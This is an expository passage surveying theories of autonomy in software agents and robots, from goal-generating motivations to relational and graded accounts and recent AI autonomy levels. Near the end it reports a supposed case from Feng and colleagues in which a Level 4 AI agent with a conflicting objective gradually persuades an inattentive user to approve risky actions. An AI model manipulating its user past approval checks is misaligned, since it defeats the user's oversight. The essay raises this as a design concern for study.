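Timothy Norman, a doctoral student at University College London, designed such an agent with his supervisor, Derek Long. It manages a warehouse, where it restocks goods, prepares customers' orders, throws out old stock and recharges itself. Norman called it "goal autonomous", meaning that it generates goals to serve several motives as circumstances change. These motives correspond to Luck and d'Inverno's motivations. Norman considered the ability to generate goals necessary for autonomy. He noted that Luck and d'Inverno had argued it was sufficient, but did not claim this himself.

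In this design, a motive is a function that takes the agent's beliefs and returns a list of goals. If the agent believes that goods that need refrigeration are in a room warmer than 5°C, the motive of maintaining stock returns the goal of moving them somewhere colder. The list may be empty, so the agent can start with no goals and acquire its first from a motive, which avoids Luck and d'Inverno's problem with the first goal.

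Norman was concerned that an agent with too many goals may spend all its time planning and never act if it thinks about each one. Many goals arise long before they need attention, such as filling an order that a customer will collect next week. Norman therefore gave each goal an alarm that keeps it out of the agent's planning until the goal becomes pressing.

Suppose a customer will arrive in three hours, give or take five minutes, and the order takes twenty minutes to prepare, give or take ten. The agent should start in two hours and forty minutes, give or take a quarter of an hour. The alarm's intensity is zero until there is some point in acting, and then rises steadily to a maximum at the latest sensible starting time. The maximum is the importance of the goal. If e is the earliest useful time to start, l the latest and i the importance, then the intensity at a time t between them is

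i × (t − e) / (l − e).

For example, an order with an importance of 8 might not be worth starting for the first 40 minutes and have a latest starting time of 160 minutes. At 100 minutes, halfway between these times, the alarm has an intensity of 4, half its maximum.

When the intensity exceeds a threshold, the agent considers the goal. The threshold tends to rise when the agent is busy with urgent and important work, so minor goals are less likely to interrupt it. The agent can then pass the goal to its planner, delete it or put it off. If it puts the goal off, the intensity drops and then climbs again more steeply, so the agent reconsiders the goal more often as the deadline approaches. A good opportunity to achieve the goal raises the intensity to its maximum. If the agent's other plans would take it far from where it needs to be, the intensity exceeds the threshold earlier.

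Norman also allowed for goals that no event prompts. The warehouse agent can read its order book only in the office, so it cannot notice a new order while it is elsewhere. Its curiosity about the order book therefore produces the goal of checking it at regular intervals, without any new decision.

The alarms supply a definite rule for how a goal becomes more pressing over time, and the agent doesn't have to compare every possible set of goals. But in this design the changing strength belongs to the goal, not the motive. An alarm can determine when the agent thinks about charging, but it does not represent how hungry the agent is. The designer still has to write the functions that determine which beliefs lead to which goals. Because the agent considers goals separately, it can also miss a good combination. With hunger at 4, the factory robot would find that attaching a tyre is better than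 either charging or pausing alone, and might never notice that charging and pausing together are better still.

Norman wrote a prototype in Miranda, a functional programming language. It managed goals but had no planner and did not simulate interaction with a warehouse. In one simulated day, the alarm for a customer's order went off at 1 p.m., and the agent postponed it. The alarm went off again at 3 p.m., and the agent took up the goal. Another order's alarm crossed the threshold again at about 4.15 p.m., but the agent did not consider it until 5 p.m. because the program checked the alarms infrequently. In the simulation, the alarms rose, triggered and receded as Norman intended. It cannot show that the alarms would get orders ready on time, because no planner turned the goals into actions.

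### Munroe's cues and kinds of motivation

Steve Munroe, a doctoral student of Luck's at the University of Southampton, went back to how motivations gain and lose strength. *Towards motivation-based decisions for worth goals* (Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno, 2003) measures this strength, called intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Intensity changes in response to cues, which are features of the environment that matter to a particular motivation. A discrete cue adds a fixed amount when some condition holds. For example, an overheating light might raise self-preservation from 0.5 to 0.7. Intensity cannot exceed a set maximum. A continuous cue changes intensity in proportion to a measurement, such as how far the stock of an item has fallen.

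The intensity of a motivation determines the worth of the goals it generates, so eating is worth more to a hungry agent. The intensity can also determine how much the agent aims to eat. Reaching the goal, or getting close to it, lowers the intensity. Munroe and colleagues formalized how a motivation rises and falls, but they specified only the inputs and outputs of the functions that calculate worth and reduce intensity. The designer still chooses the cues and the size of their effects.

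In an implemented example, an agent restocks a store with transistors and batteries. It needs ten transistors and five batteries, but has only $100 to spend and ten hours to install what it buys. Its motivation to save time has an intensity of 0.5, its motivation to restock 0.3 and its motivation to economise 0.2. The agent ranks its concerns in that order and passes them to an optimisation program, which returns a plan to buy three of each. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because a transistor takes twice as long to install as a battery in the text, but half as long in the equations. In both versions, three of each take nine hours to install and cost $90.

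The intensities seem to have made little difference to this answer. Restocking ranked above economy, so an agent that followed the ranking strictly would have exceeded its budget to get more stock. According to the equations, it could have installed ten transistors within the time limit, for $200. Buying three of each makes sense only if the budget is a fixed limit, however strong the motivation to economise is. The example shows that the parts of the mechanism can work together, but it is a weak test of whether motivations set sensible priorities.

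Munroe and Luck (2004), in *Agent Autonomy Through the 3M Motivational Taxonomy*, divided motivations into domain, social and constraint motivations, and argued that these three kinds are enough for autonomy in all the main aspects of an agent's activity. Munroe (2005), in *Motivation and Autonomy for Pre-Negotiation*, explained that domain motivations, such as tidiness in an agent that looks after a warehouse, concern the agent's role. Constraint motivations, such as concern about cost or risk, affect how the agent pursues its goals. Social motivations affect how readily it helps other agents, depending on how important each relationship is to it.

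In the restocking example, the motivation to restock is a domain motivation, and the agent's concerns about time and money are constraints. The agent has no social motivations, which Munroe and colleagues left for later work. The factory robot's achievement is clearly a domain motivation. Its hunger is harder to classify, because it produces a separate goal and does not only limit how the robot fits tyres. The classification is a useful checklist for a designer, but it does not add a new way of generating goals. Munroe's thesis uses a single model of motivation for all three kinds.

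That model replaces the search through sets of goals with a test of each goal. The designer links each goal to one or more motivations, and the agent generates the goal if any of them exceeds its own threshold. For a store of thirty goals, the agent makes thirty checks instead of a billion comparisons. The goal's worth is the intensity of the strongest motivation linked to it. Munroe acknowledged that this can undervalue a goal that serves several weaker motivations. Suppose the factory robot can visit a service bay that both charges and cools it. With hunger at 4 and self-preservation at 3, the visit would have a worth of 4. The robot would choose to fit a tyre, which has a worth of 6, even though the visit serves motivations with a combined strength of 7.

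In Munroe's experiments, a simulated buyer had to choose a seller and agree on terms before a deadline. When time was short, it could drop some issues from the negotiation, either those that would take longest to settle or those worth least to it. Both strategies led to more agreements than keeping every issue, but the gains could be small. In one comparison, dropping the least valuable issues changed the average success rate by less than two percentage points. The buyer did about equally well with either strategy.

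The strategy based on worth was the most closely connected to motivation, since in Munroe's theory a goal's worth comes from the intensity of the motivation behind it. In these experiments, however, the program assigned worth to the possible terms at random. It also generated the buyer's goals from a fixed pattern, with a set number of issues and a random deadline. The results are therefore evidence about how to prepare for a negotiation, and they do not test whether motivations lead an agent to generate the right goals at the right time.

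## How following a delegated goal differs

An agent can also adopt somebody else's goal. In Luck and d'Inverno's theory, how this happens depends on whether the agent starts as an unused object, a server agent that somebody is already using, or an autonomous agent. Their examples involve two people, Anne and Bill, who share an office.

### The cup and the table

Anne can make an empty cup her agent by pouring tea into it, which ascribes her goal of storing the tea to the cup. She doesn't have to consult anyone, because nobody else is using the cup.

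Suppose the window is open, Anne is using the cup as a paperweight, and Bill wants it for tea. He could share it, but he would have to make and drink his tea without lifting the cup off the papers. He could also persuade Anne to release it, or take it without asking and risk a quarrel. Sharing would be easier if Bill wanted to use the cup as a vase, since it can hold flowers and weigh down papers at the same time. If Anne then closed the window, the cup would lose one of its goals but would still be an agent because of the flowers.

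*Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1996) describes how Bill could decide. He estimates how each outcome would affect Anne's motivations and his own. Anne is willing to share if achieving both goals serves her motivations better than achieving hers alone. She will release the cup if Bill's goal serves her motivations better than her own does. For example, a friend who is in no hurry to finish a book may lend it because she wants to please the borrower. If Anne will do neither, Bill can still take the cup, but he has to weigh the benefit of the tea against how having annoyed her would affect him. If he cares about her, he may look for another cup. Luck and d'Inverno acknowledge that a malicious agent might take it just to annoy her.

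Bill can use a cup without considering its motivations, because it has none. But when Anne asks Bill to help move a heavy table, she cannot ascribe the goal to him. He has to adopt it himself, and he may refuse. Luck and d'Inverno call the use of a cup or a computer terminal "engagement", and reserve "cooperation" for relationships between autonomous agents. A secretary's work for an employer counts as cooperation because the secretary, unlike a terminal, can withdraw help at any point.

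Luck and d'Inverno allow one exception. If Anne knocked Bill out and laid him against the door to keep out the draught, he would have an ascribed goal, as a cup does, but he would not have adopted it and would not be cooperating.

### When an autonomous agent agrees

In *Understanding Autonomous Interaction*, d'Inverno and Luck hold that autonomous agents help one another only when it is to their advantage, not whenever they can, as many models of the time assumed. Anne can therefore only predict Bill's response to her request from what she knows of his motivations, and she has to watch what he does to find out whether she was right.

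The 1998 paper states the condition for agreeing in the same terms as the scoring of goals. Let R be the set of goals that Anne wants Bill to adopt, and let add(S) be the effect on his motivations of adding any set S from his goal base B. Bill adopts R only if there is no other set S ⊆ B for which

add(S) > add(R).

Since S can be the empty set, adopting R must be at least as good for Bill as adding no goals.

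Suppose, for illustration, that Bill knows of two goals he could pursue now, moving the table and eating lunch. His wish to please Anne has a strength of 6, but the effort of lifting subtracts 2, so moving the table scores 4. He cannot do both at once, and holding both goals would take 10 points off their combined score. At eleven o'clock his hunger is 3, so moving the table is the best option and he agrees. At one o'clock his hunger is 7, so lunch scores higher and he refuses the same request.

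Bill can also drop a goal he has adopted. Suppose he agrees at eleven, but before they start, Anne takes the cup holding his flowers. His wish to please her falls from 6 to 1. Moving the table now scores −1, so he gains a point by dropping the goal. Luck and d'Inverno give a similar example, in which Anne destroys some relationship that matters to Bill and he stops helping her. They say dropping the goal must be his best course of action, although their schema for this operation omits the comparison.

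Hunger alone would not make Bill back out. If his hunger reaches 7 after he has agreed to help Anne, he carries on helping, as the factory robot carries on fitting tyres. Bill would have refused if Anne had asked him then. He has no motivation to keep promises, although his behaviour looks like keeping one.

An agent accepts a goal under almost the same condition as it generates one. Luck and d'Inverno embrace this similarity and call adoption and origination "related forms of goal generation". But if moving the table was already Bill's best option, he should have generated that goal without being asked. Anne's request must therefore change something, most naturally by letting Bill know that moving the table would please her. In the 1998 version, the goal's score depends only on Bill's motivations and existing goals, so learning this cannot affect it directly. In the 2012 version by d'Inverno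 and Luck, the score also depends on the agent's current perceptions, so a request can raise it.

The alternatives also include larger sets of goals that contain the requested one, which makes the condition stricter. If Bill would do best by moving the table and watering a plant, he cannot adopt only the goal of moving the table. He has to either generate the goal of watering the plant first or adopt both goals together.

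d'Inverno and Luck describe autonomous agents as selfish, on the grounds that even an altruistic goal serves a "selfish" motivation. This sounds more cynical than it is. Bill's concern for Anne is one of his own motivations, and it can be enough to make him help her. The theory requires only that his reason for helping be his own, which is compatible with his caring about her for her own sake.

### Subgoals, accepted goals and originated goals

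Suppose three robots each move some boxes out of a corridor, and their behavior looks the same. A dispatcher ordered the first to deliver a parcel, and the boxes are in its way. It has no motivations, and clearing the corridor is a subgoal of the delivery. A caretaker asked the second to clear the corridor, and it accepted the goal because it has a motivation to help the caretaker. The third has a motivation for tidiness and generated the goal itself.

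The absence of an instruction does not show that a goal is original, since nobody told either the delivery robot or the tidy robot to touch the boxes. On the generative view, the delivery robot is not autonomous, even though it thought of moving the boxes by itself, but the helpful robot is autonomous while doing exactly what the caretaker asked. Making subgoals does not show that an agent lacks autonomy, since Bill may generate the subgoal of fetching a trolley once he has agreed to move the table.

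Current AI agents often have considerable freedom to set subgoals. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), they interpret vague instructions in ordinary language, so users delegate both the task and considerable authority over how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers agents with "full autonomy", which can pursue any number of subgoals without explicit permission. This is autonomy in the sense of independence, because the subgoals may all serve a task someone else set.

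An agent with this much freedom can surprise its user without having produced its own goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces what an agent does for a user to a mandate, a record of what the user has authorised, which the user can revoke. If the agent misunderstands the mandate, its later behaviour will be affected. An agent that deletes important messages when asked for a tidy inbox may have misunderstood "tidy" rather than acquired a motive of its own.

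Watching the robots is not enough, so an engineer would have to intervene. One test is to cancel the instruction and leave the robot's motivations alone. Another is to keep the instruction and weaken the relevant motivation until it no longer justifies the effort. If each robot has only the reason described above, the results should be as follows.

| Source of the goal | Cancel the instruction | Weaken the motivation |
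|---|---|---|
| Subgoal of the delivery | Stops | Carries on, since it has no motivation to weaken |
| Accepted from the caretaker | Stops | Stops |
| Originated from tidiness | Carries on, since it has no instruction to cancel | Stops |

Cancelling the instruction cannot distinguish the delivery robot from the helpful one, because the helpful robot also stops once clearing the corridor will no longer please the caretaker. Weakening the helpful robot's motivation does distinguish them, because it gives up while the caretaker's request still stands. The tidy robot also gives up when its motivation is weakened, so the engineer needs both tests to tell the three apart.

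Neither test is foolproof. A robot might keep clearing a corridor after the task is cancelled because its program does not check for cancellations, or because it has lost the record of why it was clearing the corridor, as in Sloman and Croucher's example of a subgoal that becomes an end in itself. The robot that seems tidy might be following an old standing order, perhaps one written into its program.

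A robot might also find a new reason to do the same thing. *La VIDA* proposes an agent that can find new goals when events invalidate its existing ones. The new goals should be broadly useful in its environment, use its skills and respect social norms. If the dispatcher cancelled the delivery, such an agent might keep clearing the corridor because a clear corridor is useful. An engineer who saw only that it kept clearing the corridor could wrongly conclude that it had never been doing so for the delivery.

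Weakening a motivation usually requires access to the robot's internal workings, although an engineer can sometimes do it indirectly, such as by charging the battery to reduce hunger. The engineer also has to know which part of the program is the motivation. The delivery robot might store a number for the priority of its order, and lowering that number could also make the robot stop. The test therefore requires distinguishing a motivation from a goal with a variable priority, which Luck and d'Inverno's theory does not always make possible.

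### Choosing to obey

Bill knew what Anne wanted when he agreed to move the table. People also agree to follow instructions they have not yet heard, as soldiers do when they enlist. Luck and colleagues consider this kind of submission compatible with autonomy.

The political philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970) took the opposite view in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, arguing that an autonomous person may do what someone else says, but not because that person said it. On a sinking ship, a passenger may follow the captain's orders to avoid adding to the confusion. The passenger isn't really obeying the captain, since the same reasoning would apply if everyone were following another passenger's orders. By contrast, a patient who accepts whatever treatment a doctor prescribes gives up autonomy in matters of health, though Wolff thought this could be reasonable.

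Under the condition for voluntary adoption, Bill is like the passenger. He compares each request with his alternatives, so he treats an order from Anne as just another request. An autonomous agent that had to assess every instruction this way could never submit to another agent, although it could still cooperate.

However, assessing every instruction would defeat the purpose of deferring to an expert. Suppose an agent chooses the right treatment six times in ten, and a doctor does so nine times in ten. If the agent overrules the doctor whenever they disagree, it always ends up with its own choice, which is right only six times in ten. To benefit from the doctor's knowledge, the agent must sometimes accept a treatment it would have rejected.

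The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended authority on similar grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first person's directives as binding than by relying on their own judgement. A binding directive is both a reason to do something and a reason to disregard certain competing considerations. For example, a manager's instruction may require an employee to disregard that another task would be more efficient, but not that the work is dangerous.

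Luck and d'Inverno's theory can accommodate this kind of submission if the agent treats deference as a goal. Suppose its goal base contains the goal of following the doctor's prescriptions. A motivation to stay healthy could lead it to select that goal, and each prescription would then supply a subgoal. The agent would need to apply the condition for voluntary adoption only once, when deciding whether to defer, rather than for every pill. If the doctor proved incompetent, the agent could drop the goal of deferring, and the subgoals would lose their purpose.

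On this account, an agent can coherently choose to submit, and it remains autonomous in the generative sense because it keeps its motivations. Wolff could accept the account and still say that the patient has given up autonomy by leaving the final decisions about treatment to the doctor, because for Wolff autonomy consists in making those decisions oneself. He did think that people who give up their autonomy remain responsible for what they do, even if they obey every command.

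The generative theory can explain why submission does not end an agent's autonomy, but it is less satisfying when the agent cannot change its mind, because it gives the same answer. A soldier who enlists for life, under officers who will never release him, still has his motivations. According to the theory, he is as autonomous as he was before he enlisted, even if he can no longer act on any of the goals those motivations produce. Luck and d'Inverno likewise still call Bill an autonomous agent while he lies unconscious against the door.

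## The view that autonomy is a relation and comes in degrees

Supporters of the relational view think that calling someone autonomous is incomplete without saying from whom and in what respect. On their view, the generative theory leaves this out when it implies that the soldier who enlists for life is as autonomous as ever. He may be autonomous from his parents, who no longer have any say in his life, but he is hardly autonomous from his officers. Most supporters also think autonomy comes in degrees, since officers can control more or less of a soldier's day.

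### Autonomy from whom, and for what

Cristiano Castelfranchi set out the relational view in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), which distinguishes between autonomy from the environment and autonomy from other agents.

Autonomy from the environment is puzzling because outside events help to cause everything an agent does. Castelfranchi answers that a stimulus affects a cognitive agent through the agent's goals. In slides for a 2011 lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi explains that such an agent interprets a stimulus as showing whether its goal is satisfied, and acts only if it is not. For example, an open door means success to a robot that is airing a room and failure to one that is keeping a cat in, so the door alone does not determine what either robot will do.

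Autonomy from other agents can be executive or motivational. An agent with executive autonomy has some freedom over when and how to carry out a task, even if the task came from someone else. An agent with motivational autonomy has goals of its own.

Castelfranchi also proposed a "double filter" to protect an agent from other agents' influence. Huber explains in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* that the agent has to reason about outside information before accepting it, and that outside influences can change its goals only through its beliefs. Suppose a stranger tells a delivery robot that the customer has moved and asks for the parcel. The robot first considers whether the story is credible. Even if it believes the stranger, it needs a reason of its own to adopt the goal of handing over the parcel.

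A threat or a bribe can give an agent a reason to adopt a goal, but not a reason to believe something. A bribed witness may say that the traffic light was green without believing it. Castelfranchi calls this the "non negotiability of beliefs", and it gives an agent some protection even from people who have power over it.

Autonomy is always from someone and for something, so an agent can have it in one respect and lack it in another. In Castelfranchi's definition, which *Test Agents* (2018) summarises, an agent lacks autonomy from another agent with respect to a task if it depends on that agent for the means to perform the task. This can change within a day. A robot that carried a box upstairs alone in the morning may need another robot's help in the afternoon, when its battery is low.

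Other agents can also increase an agent's autonomy. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, argue that acting within a group limits an agent but may also give it new powers and resources. A climber roped to two others cannot set her own pace, but she can attempt routes she could not climb alone.

In a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, Castelfranchi describes "goal autonomy" as a crucial dimension of autonomy. A system has it when its own internal motives guide it. Another dimension is autonomy in believing, which includes having independent sources of information. A robot driven by its own need to recharge would have goal autonomy, but if it believed anyone who told it where the charging point was, a stranger could control where it went to recharge.

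The 2011 slides call goal autonomy the "complete/deep/true form" of autonomy. Castelfranchi therefore agrees with Luck and d'Inverno that an agent's own goals are important, but disagrees about whether anything else counts as autonomy.

### Motivated agents under outside control

Huber's sharper objection to Luck and d'Inverno is that their definition does not require an agent's motivations to originate inside it. An outside force could therefore dominate the agent completely, and the agent would still count as autonomous under it. Suppose someone can raise or lower a robot's hunger by remote control. Whenever the hunger rises, the robot generates the goal of charging, as the theory requires, but that person decides when this happens.

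Huber proposes measuring how well an agent's internal workings are insulated from outside influence. The score for goals is the smallest number of stages of representation and reasoning that an influence must pass through to change them. Beliefs, intentions and capabilities get separate scores. A score of zero for goals means that others can write goals directly into the agent. An infinite score means that nobody can influence its goals, which Huber thinks would probably indicate a "completely sociopathic agent".

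Counting stages is a crude measure, because a stage at which the agent accepts every request counts as much as one at which it rejects most of them. Huber's comment on the infinite score also shows that more autonomy, in this sense, is not always better, because an agent that nobody can influence cannot benefit from a warning.

### Sharing decisions

K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, engineers at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to describe how people and programs share decisions in a team. In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (2002), they start from the fact that no agent is free from every kind of intervention. Others can change an agent's surroundings, influence its beliefs or help decide which subgoals it pursues. They consider freedom from this last kind of intervention the main dimension of autonomy. They define an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal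 as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by other agents.

If autonomy is a relation between an agent and a goal, it can be assessed separately for each goal, which helps with an old argument about whether a thermostat is autonomous. A thermostat autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range, but it does not autonomously choose the temperature. People who agree on both points can disagree about the thermostat's overall autonomy only if they disagree about which goal matters more.

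In slides with the same title, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) place styles of decision-making on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, an agent makes no decisions and obeys a master. At 1, it plans alone and may also give orders to others. In between, team members share the decisions.

For illustration, suppose that delivering a parcel involves ten equally important decisions. The robot makes six of them alone, the dispatcher makes two, and they share the remaining two equally. The robot's degree of autonomy for the delivery is

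(6 + 2 × ½) / 10 = 0.7.

If the robot makes every decision about keeping its battery charged, its degree of autonomy for that goal is 1. The average of the two degrees, 0.85, would mean little unless we knew how important each goal is.

One advantage of a scale is that it shows changes in who makes the decisions. If the robot loses radio contact with the dispatcher and takes over all ten decisions, its autonomy for the delivery rises from 0.7 to 1. The absolute view cannot show this change, because the robot's motivations, if it has any, stay the same. Barber and Martin wanted agents to reorganise their decision-making in this way while a system was running, to suit their situation.

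But Barber and Martin's measure applies to how an agent pursues a goal, not to how it came to have that goal. A robot that plans every detail of a delivery scores 1 even if a dispatcher ordered the delivery. One could treat the delivery as a means to a higher goal, such as serving customers, and consider who decided on that means. The agent's highest goal, however, which they call its "inherent purpose", is not a means to anything else, so the measure doesn't apply to it and a theory of where goals come from is needed instead.

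### Boden's three aspects of control

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden graded autonomy mainly by how an agent's own mechanisms work. In *Autonomy*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler explains the three aspects of control that she considered crucial.

The first is how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct the agent's behaviour. If two identical robots can learn, and one spends a year in a hospital and the other in a warehouse, they may then respond differently to a person standing in a corridor. Their behaviour then depends on their individual histories as well as on their surroundings and original programming.

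The second is how far the agent generates these mechanisms itself, instead of receiving them from a designer. Boden had in mind self-organisation, in which order emerges from many local interactions without central direction. In Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of flocking, each virtual bird stays near its neighbours without getting too close and moves at about their speed. The birds form a flock that can steer around obstacles, although none of the rules describes a flock. Wheeler points out that self-organisation also occurs in slime moulds and some chemical reactions, so it is not enough for autonomy.

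The third is how far the agent can reflect on its mechanisms and change them. The clearest examples come from conscious human thought, as when someone notices a habit of interrupting people and decides to stop. A robot might discover that its rule of always taking the shortest route makes it late, and replace the rule.

On this account, an agent is more autonomous the higher it scores on each aspect. Wheeler pictures these scores as a position in a three-dimensional space. The comparison is clear only when one agent scores at least as high as another on all three aspects. If one robot learns more from experience and the other is better at changing its own rules, ranking the robots requires deciding how much each ability counts.

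Boden's aspects suggest what degrees of goal generation might look like. Suppose two robots generate goals from hunger. The first has a fixed link between a low battery and the goal of charging. The second has learned from experience how early it needs to charge, and can revise that rule when conditions change. Under Luck and d'Inverno's definition, they are equally autonomous, but Boden's account gives a reason to rank the second higher. Wheeler considers Boden's account useful but incomplete, because it does not explain how an agent could arrive at its own plan for its life.

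### Recent accounts that set the origin of goals aside

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that researchers have no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy in AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some scales are based on how well an agent performs tasks, some on the agent's role and some on the user's role.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. To show that designers can choose the level of autonomy, it describes a hypothetical case in which the same model, with the same tools, receives the same request at five levels. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

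| Level | User's role | How the research proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but cannot take over |
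| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it needs something like a password or approval for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator can have a great deal if it runs unsupervised. They define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so even at Level 5 the agent is working on a goal that someone else gave it, and its autonomy is entirely executive.

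To find an agent's level, they suggest running it first without help, then increasing the user's involvement until it succeeds. This makes the level depend partly on capability, which they had separated from autonomy. An agent that never consulted anyone but wrote poor reports would fail the first run, so it would not count as Level 5, even though its design meant the user could only watch.

João Dias Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* makes autonomy depend on authority instead of involvement. An agent is delegated if someone holds a revocable mandate over it, and autonomous if nobody does. It does not matter whether the agent generated its goals, had them from the start or received them from someone who then gave up all authority over their pursuit.

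Ownership also does not determine whether an agent is autonomous, because a person can own an agent and be able to shut it down without holding a mandate over its behaviour. By this definition, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives by itself. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

The distinction matters for accountability. While a mandate is in force, the agent is answerable for its behaviour to the person who granted the mandate. When there is no mandate, Ferreira holds the agent's current owner responsible for it.

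Ferreira's account is relational but doesn't allow for degrees of autonomy, since either someone holds a mandate or nobody does. Boden's allows for degrees but mostly concerns the agent itself. One can therefore accept that autonomy is a relation without accepting that it comes in degrees, or vice versa.

### A motivated robot and an unsupervised probe

Two cases show how far these accounts diverge. In the first, a household robot generates its own goals from two motivations, tidiness and curiosity. Its owner has authorised it to look after the house and can revoke that authority at any time.

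An ocean probe has one fixed goal, to record water temperatures, and no motivations. It plans its own route, decides which readings matter most and learns from its mistakes. Its builders assigned the goal but gave up all authority over how the probe pursues it, keeping only an off-switch.

| Account | What autonomy depends on | Household robot | Ocean probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck and d'Inverno | Having motivations that can generate goals | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
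| Castelfranchi | Independence from a particular agent in a particular respect | Has its own goals, but depends on its owner for permission | Executive autonomy only |
| Barber and Martin | Share in deciding how to pursue each goal | Depends on how much the owner decides | Complete for its one goal |
| Feng and colleagues | How little involvement the design leaves to the user | Depends on how often it must consult the owner | Level 5 |
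| Ferreira | Absence of a revocable mandate | Delegated | Autonomous |

Luck and d'Inverno's theory and Ferreira's give opposite answers in both cases, even if everyone agrees on how each machine works. Suppose the owner revokes the household robot's mandate but leaves it running. By Ferreira's definition, the robot then becomes autonomous, although nothing inside it has changed. This is an odd way to describe the robot, but a reasonable way to mark a change in who is responsible for it.

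The generative theory also has the awkward result that the probe is not autonomous, even though nobody can give it a new goal or correct its route. Knowing that its goal came from its builders doesn't help a ship's captain who finds it in the way. Castelfranchi's account describes both cases more fully because it separates having one's own goals from being free to act. The robot has its own goals but needs permission, while the probe is free to act but has no goals of its own.

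### Dependence and control over motivations

Defenders of the absolute view reply, as they did about Michael and his paper, that depending on others does not make an agent less autonomous. Luck and colleagues contrast this with Barber and Martin's earlier work, in which an agent acting alone is completely autonomous because it holds all the decision-making power. By that standard, a castaway on an empty island is completely autonomous, although he may be unable to get most of what he wants.

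The reply works against the view that every kind of dependence reduces every kind of autonomy, but Castelfranchi does not hold that view. Michael depends on his co-author to finish the paper but not to want to write it, so he can have goal autonomy even if he lacks autonomy from the co-author in carrying out the project. Luck and colleagues also use "autonomy" relationally when they observe that an employer gives an employee more autonomy over a task as trust grows, which they would classify as variable autonomy.

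The more serious question is whether generating goals can itself come in degrees. Luck and colleagues raised this possibility in a parenthesis and set it aside. Huber's objection helps show what such degrees might be. Suppose the factory robot always follows its strongest motivation, its achievement motivation stays at 6, and an operator can add up to 3 points to its hunger by remote control. The operator can make the robot charge only when its battery has already raised its hunger above 3. An operator who can add up to 10 points can make it charge at any time. In both cases the robot uses its hunger to generate the goal of charging, but it has much less control over its goals in the second.

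A defender of the absolute view could compare the operator to a baker who lets the smell of bread drift into the street. The smell makes people hungry, but they generate the goal of eating themselves rather than adopting it from the baker. Influencing someone's motivations is different from giving them a goal, so there may still be a sharp line between generated and adopted goals.

But this line does not show that all agents that generate goals are equally autonomous. The baker's customers can walk past, whereas the second operator can make the robot charge whenever the operator wants. If autonomy means governing oneself, as its Greek roots suggest, this difference in control matters. The absolute view can keep its sharp boundary, but it gives no good reason to ignore such differences among goal-generating agents.

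### How far the dispute is verbal

Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, compares theories of autonomy by whether they apply to the whole agent or only to part of it, whether they define autonomy by reference to other agents, and whether they allow degrees. Luck and d'Inverno's theory applies to the whole agent, makes no reference to other agents and does not allow degrees. Barber and Martin's applies to each goal separately, refers to other agents and allows degrees. Sanchis regards autonomy as a property with vague boundaries, which can be modelled in different ways as long as the models do not contradict each other.

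Much of the dispute disappears if one avoids the word "autonomy". Luck and d'Inverno can say that the household robot generates its own goals, Ferreira can say that the robot's owner holds a mandate over it, and both statements are true. Both sides can also accept that the ocean probe works without supervision on a goal it did not generate.

Two disagreements remain. One is whether agents that generate goals can differ in how much they control those goals, and here the relational view has the better case. The other is whether having one's own goals is more fundamental than the other kinds of autonomy. Castelfranchi calls goal autonomy the "true form", which partly supports Luck and d'Inverno, but the other kinds can still matter.

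Which notion to use depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding how often a person should check an agent's work needs something like the five levels. A team that may lose radio contact needs to know who will make each decision, and a court deciding who is responsible for an accident needs to know who held authority over the agent. Predicting what an agent will do without instructions requires knowing whether it can generate goals. The household robot will probably find something to tidy, while a server agent with no current task will wait for one.

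Using one notion of autonomy in place of another can hide a danger. Feng and colleagues worry that a Level 4 agent whose objective conflicts with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The agent would remain at Level 4 because its design still requires the user's approval. To foresee the danger, the user would need to know the agent's objective as well as its level.

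## The view that designed motivations are not the agent's own

Some critics conclude that a designed machine has no goals of its own, even if it generates all its goals and nobody interferes with them afterwards, because its designer decided what kinds of goals it would ever have. A designer who gives a robot hunger has a more lasting influence on its goals than an operator who occasionally raises that hunger by remote control.

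### The factory's purpose and the robot's

This objection applies easily to Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot, whose achievement motivation is a drive to fit tyres. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because nobody imposes its goals. But the factory's owner wants tyres fitted, and has no need to impose that goal on a robot whose motivation already produces it. Critics can therefore say that the task is still delegated to the robot, because the designer has built in a motivation that replaces the orders to fit each tyre.

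Their founding paper contains a definition that helps the critics. By that definition, objects become agents by being useful to someone, and an agent is autonomous when it is useful to itself. A robot that fits tyres all day serves the factory, but it is hard to see what it does for itself, since only the owner would lose anything if the production line stood idle.

The robot's hunger is a less clear case. Charging seems to benefit the robot as well as the owner, because the robot cannot do anything with a flat battery. But the owner wants the robot to have hunger for the same reason as achievement, which is to get tyres fitted, and the robot cannot fit them unless it is charged.

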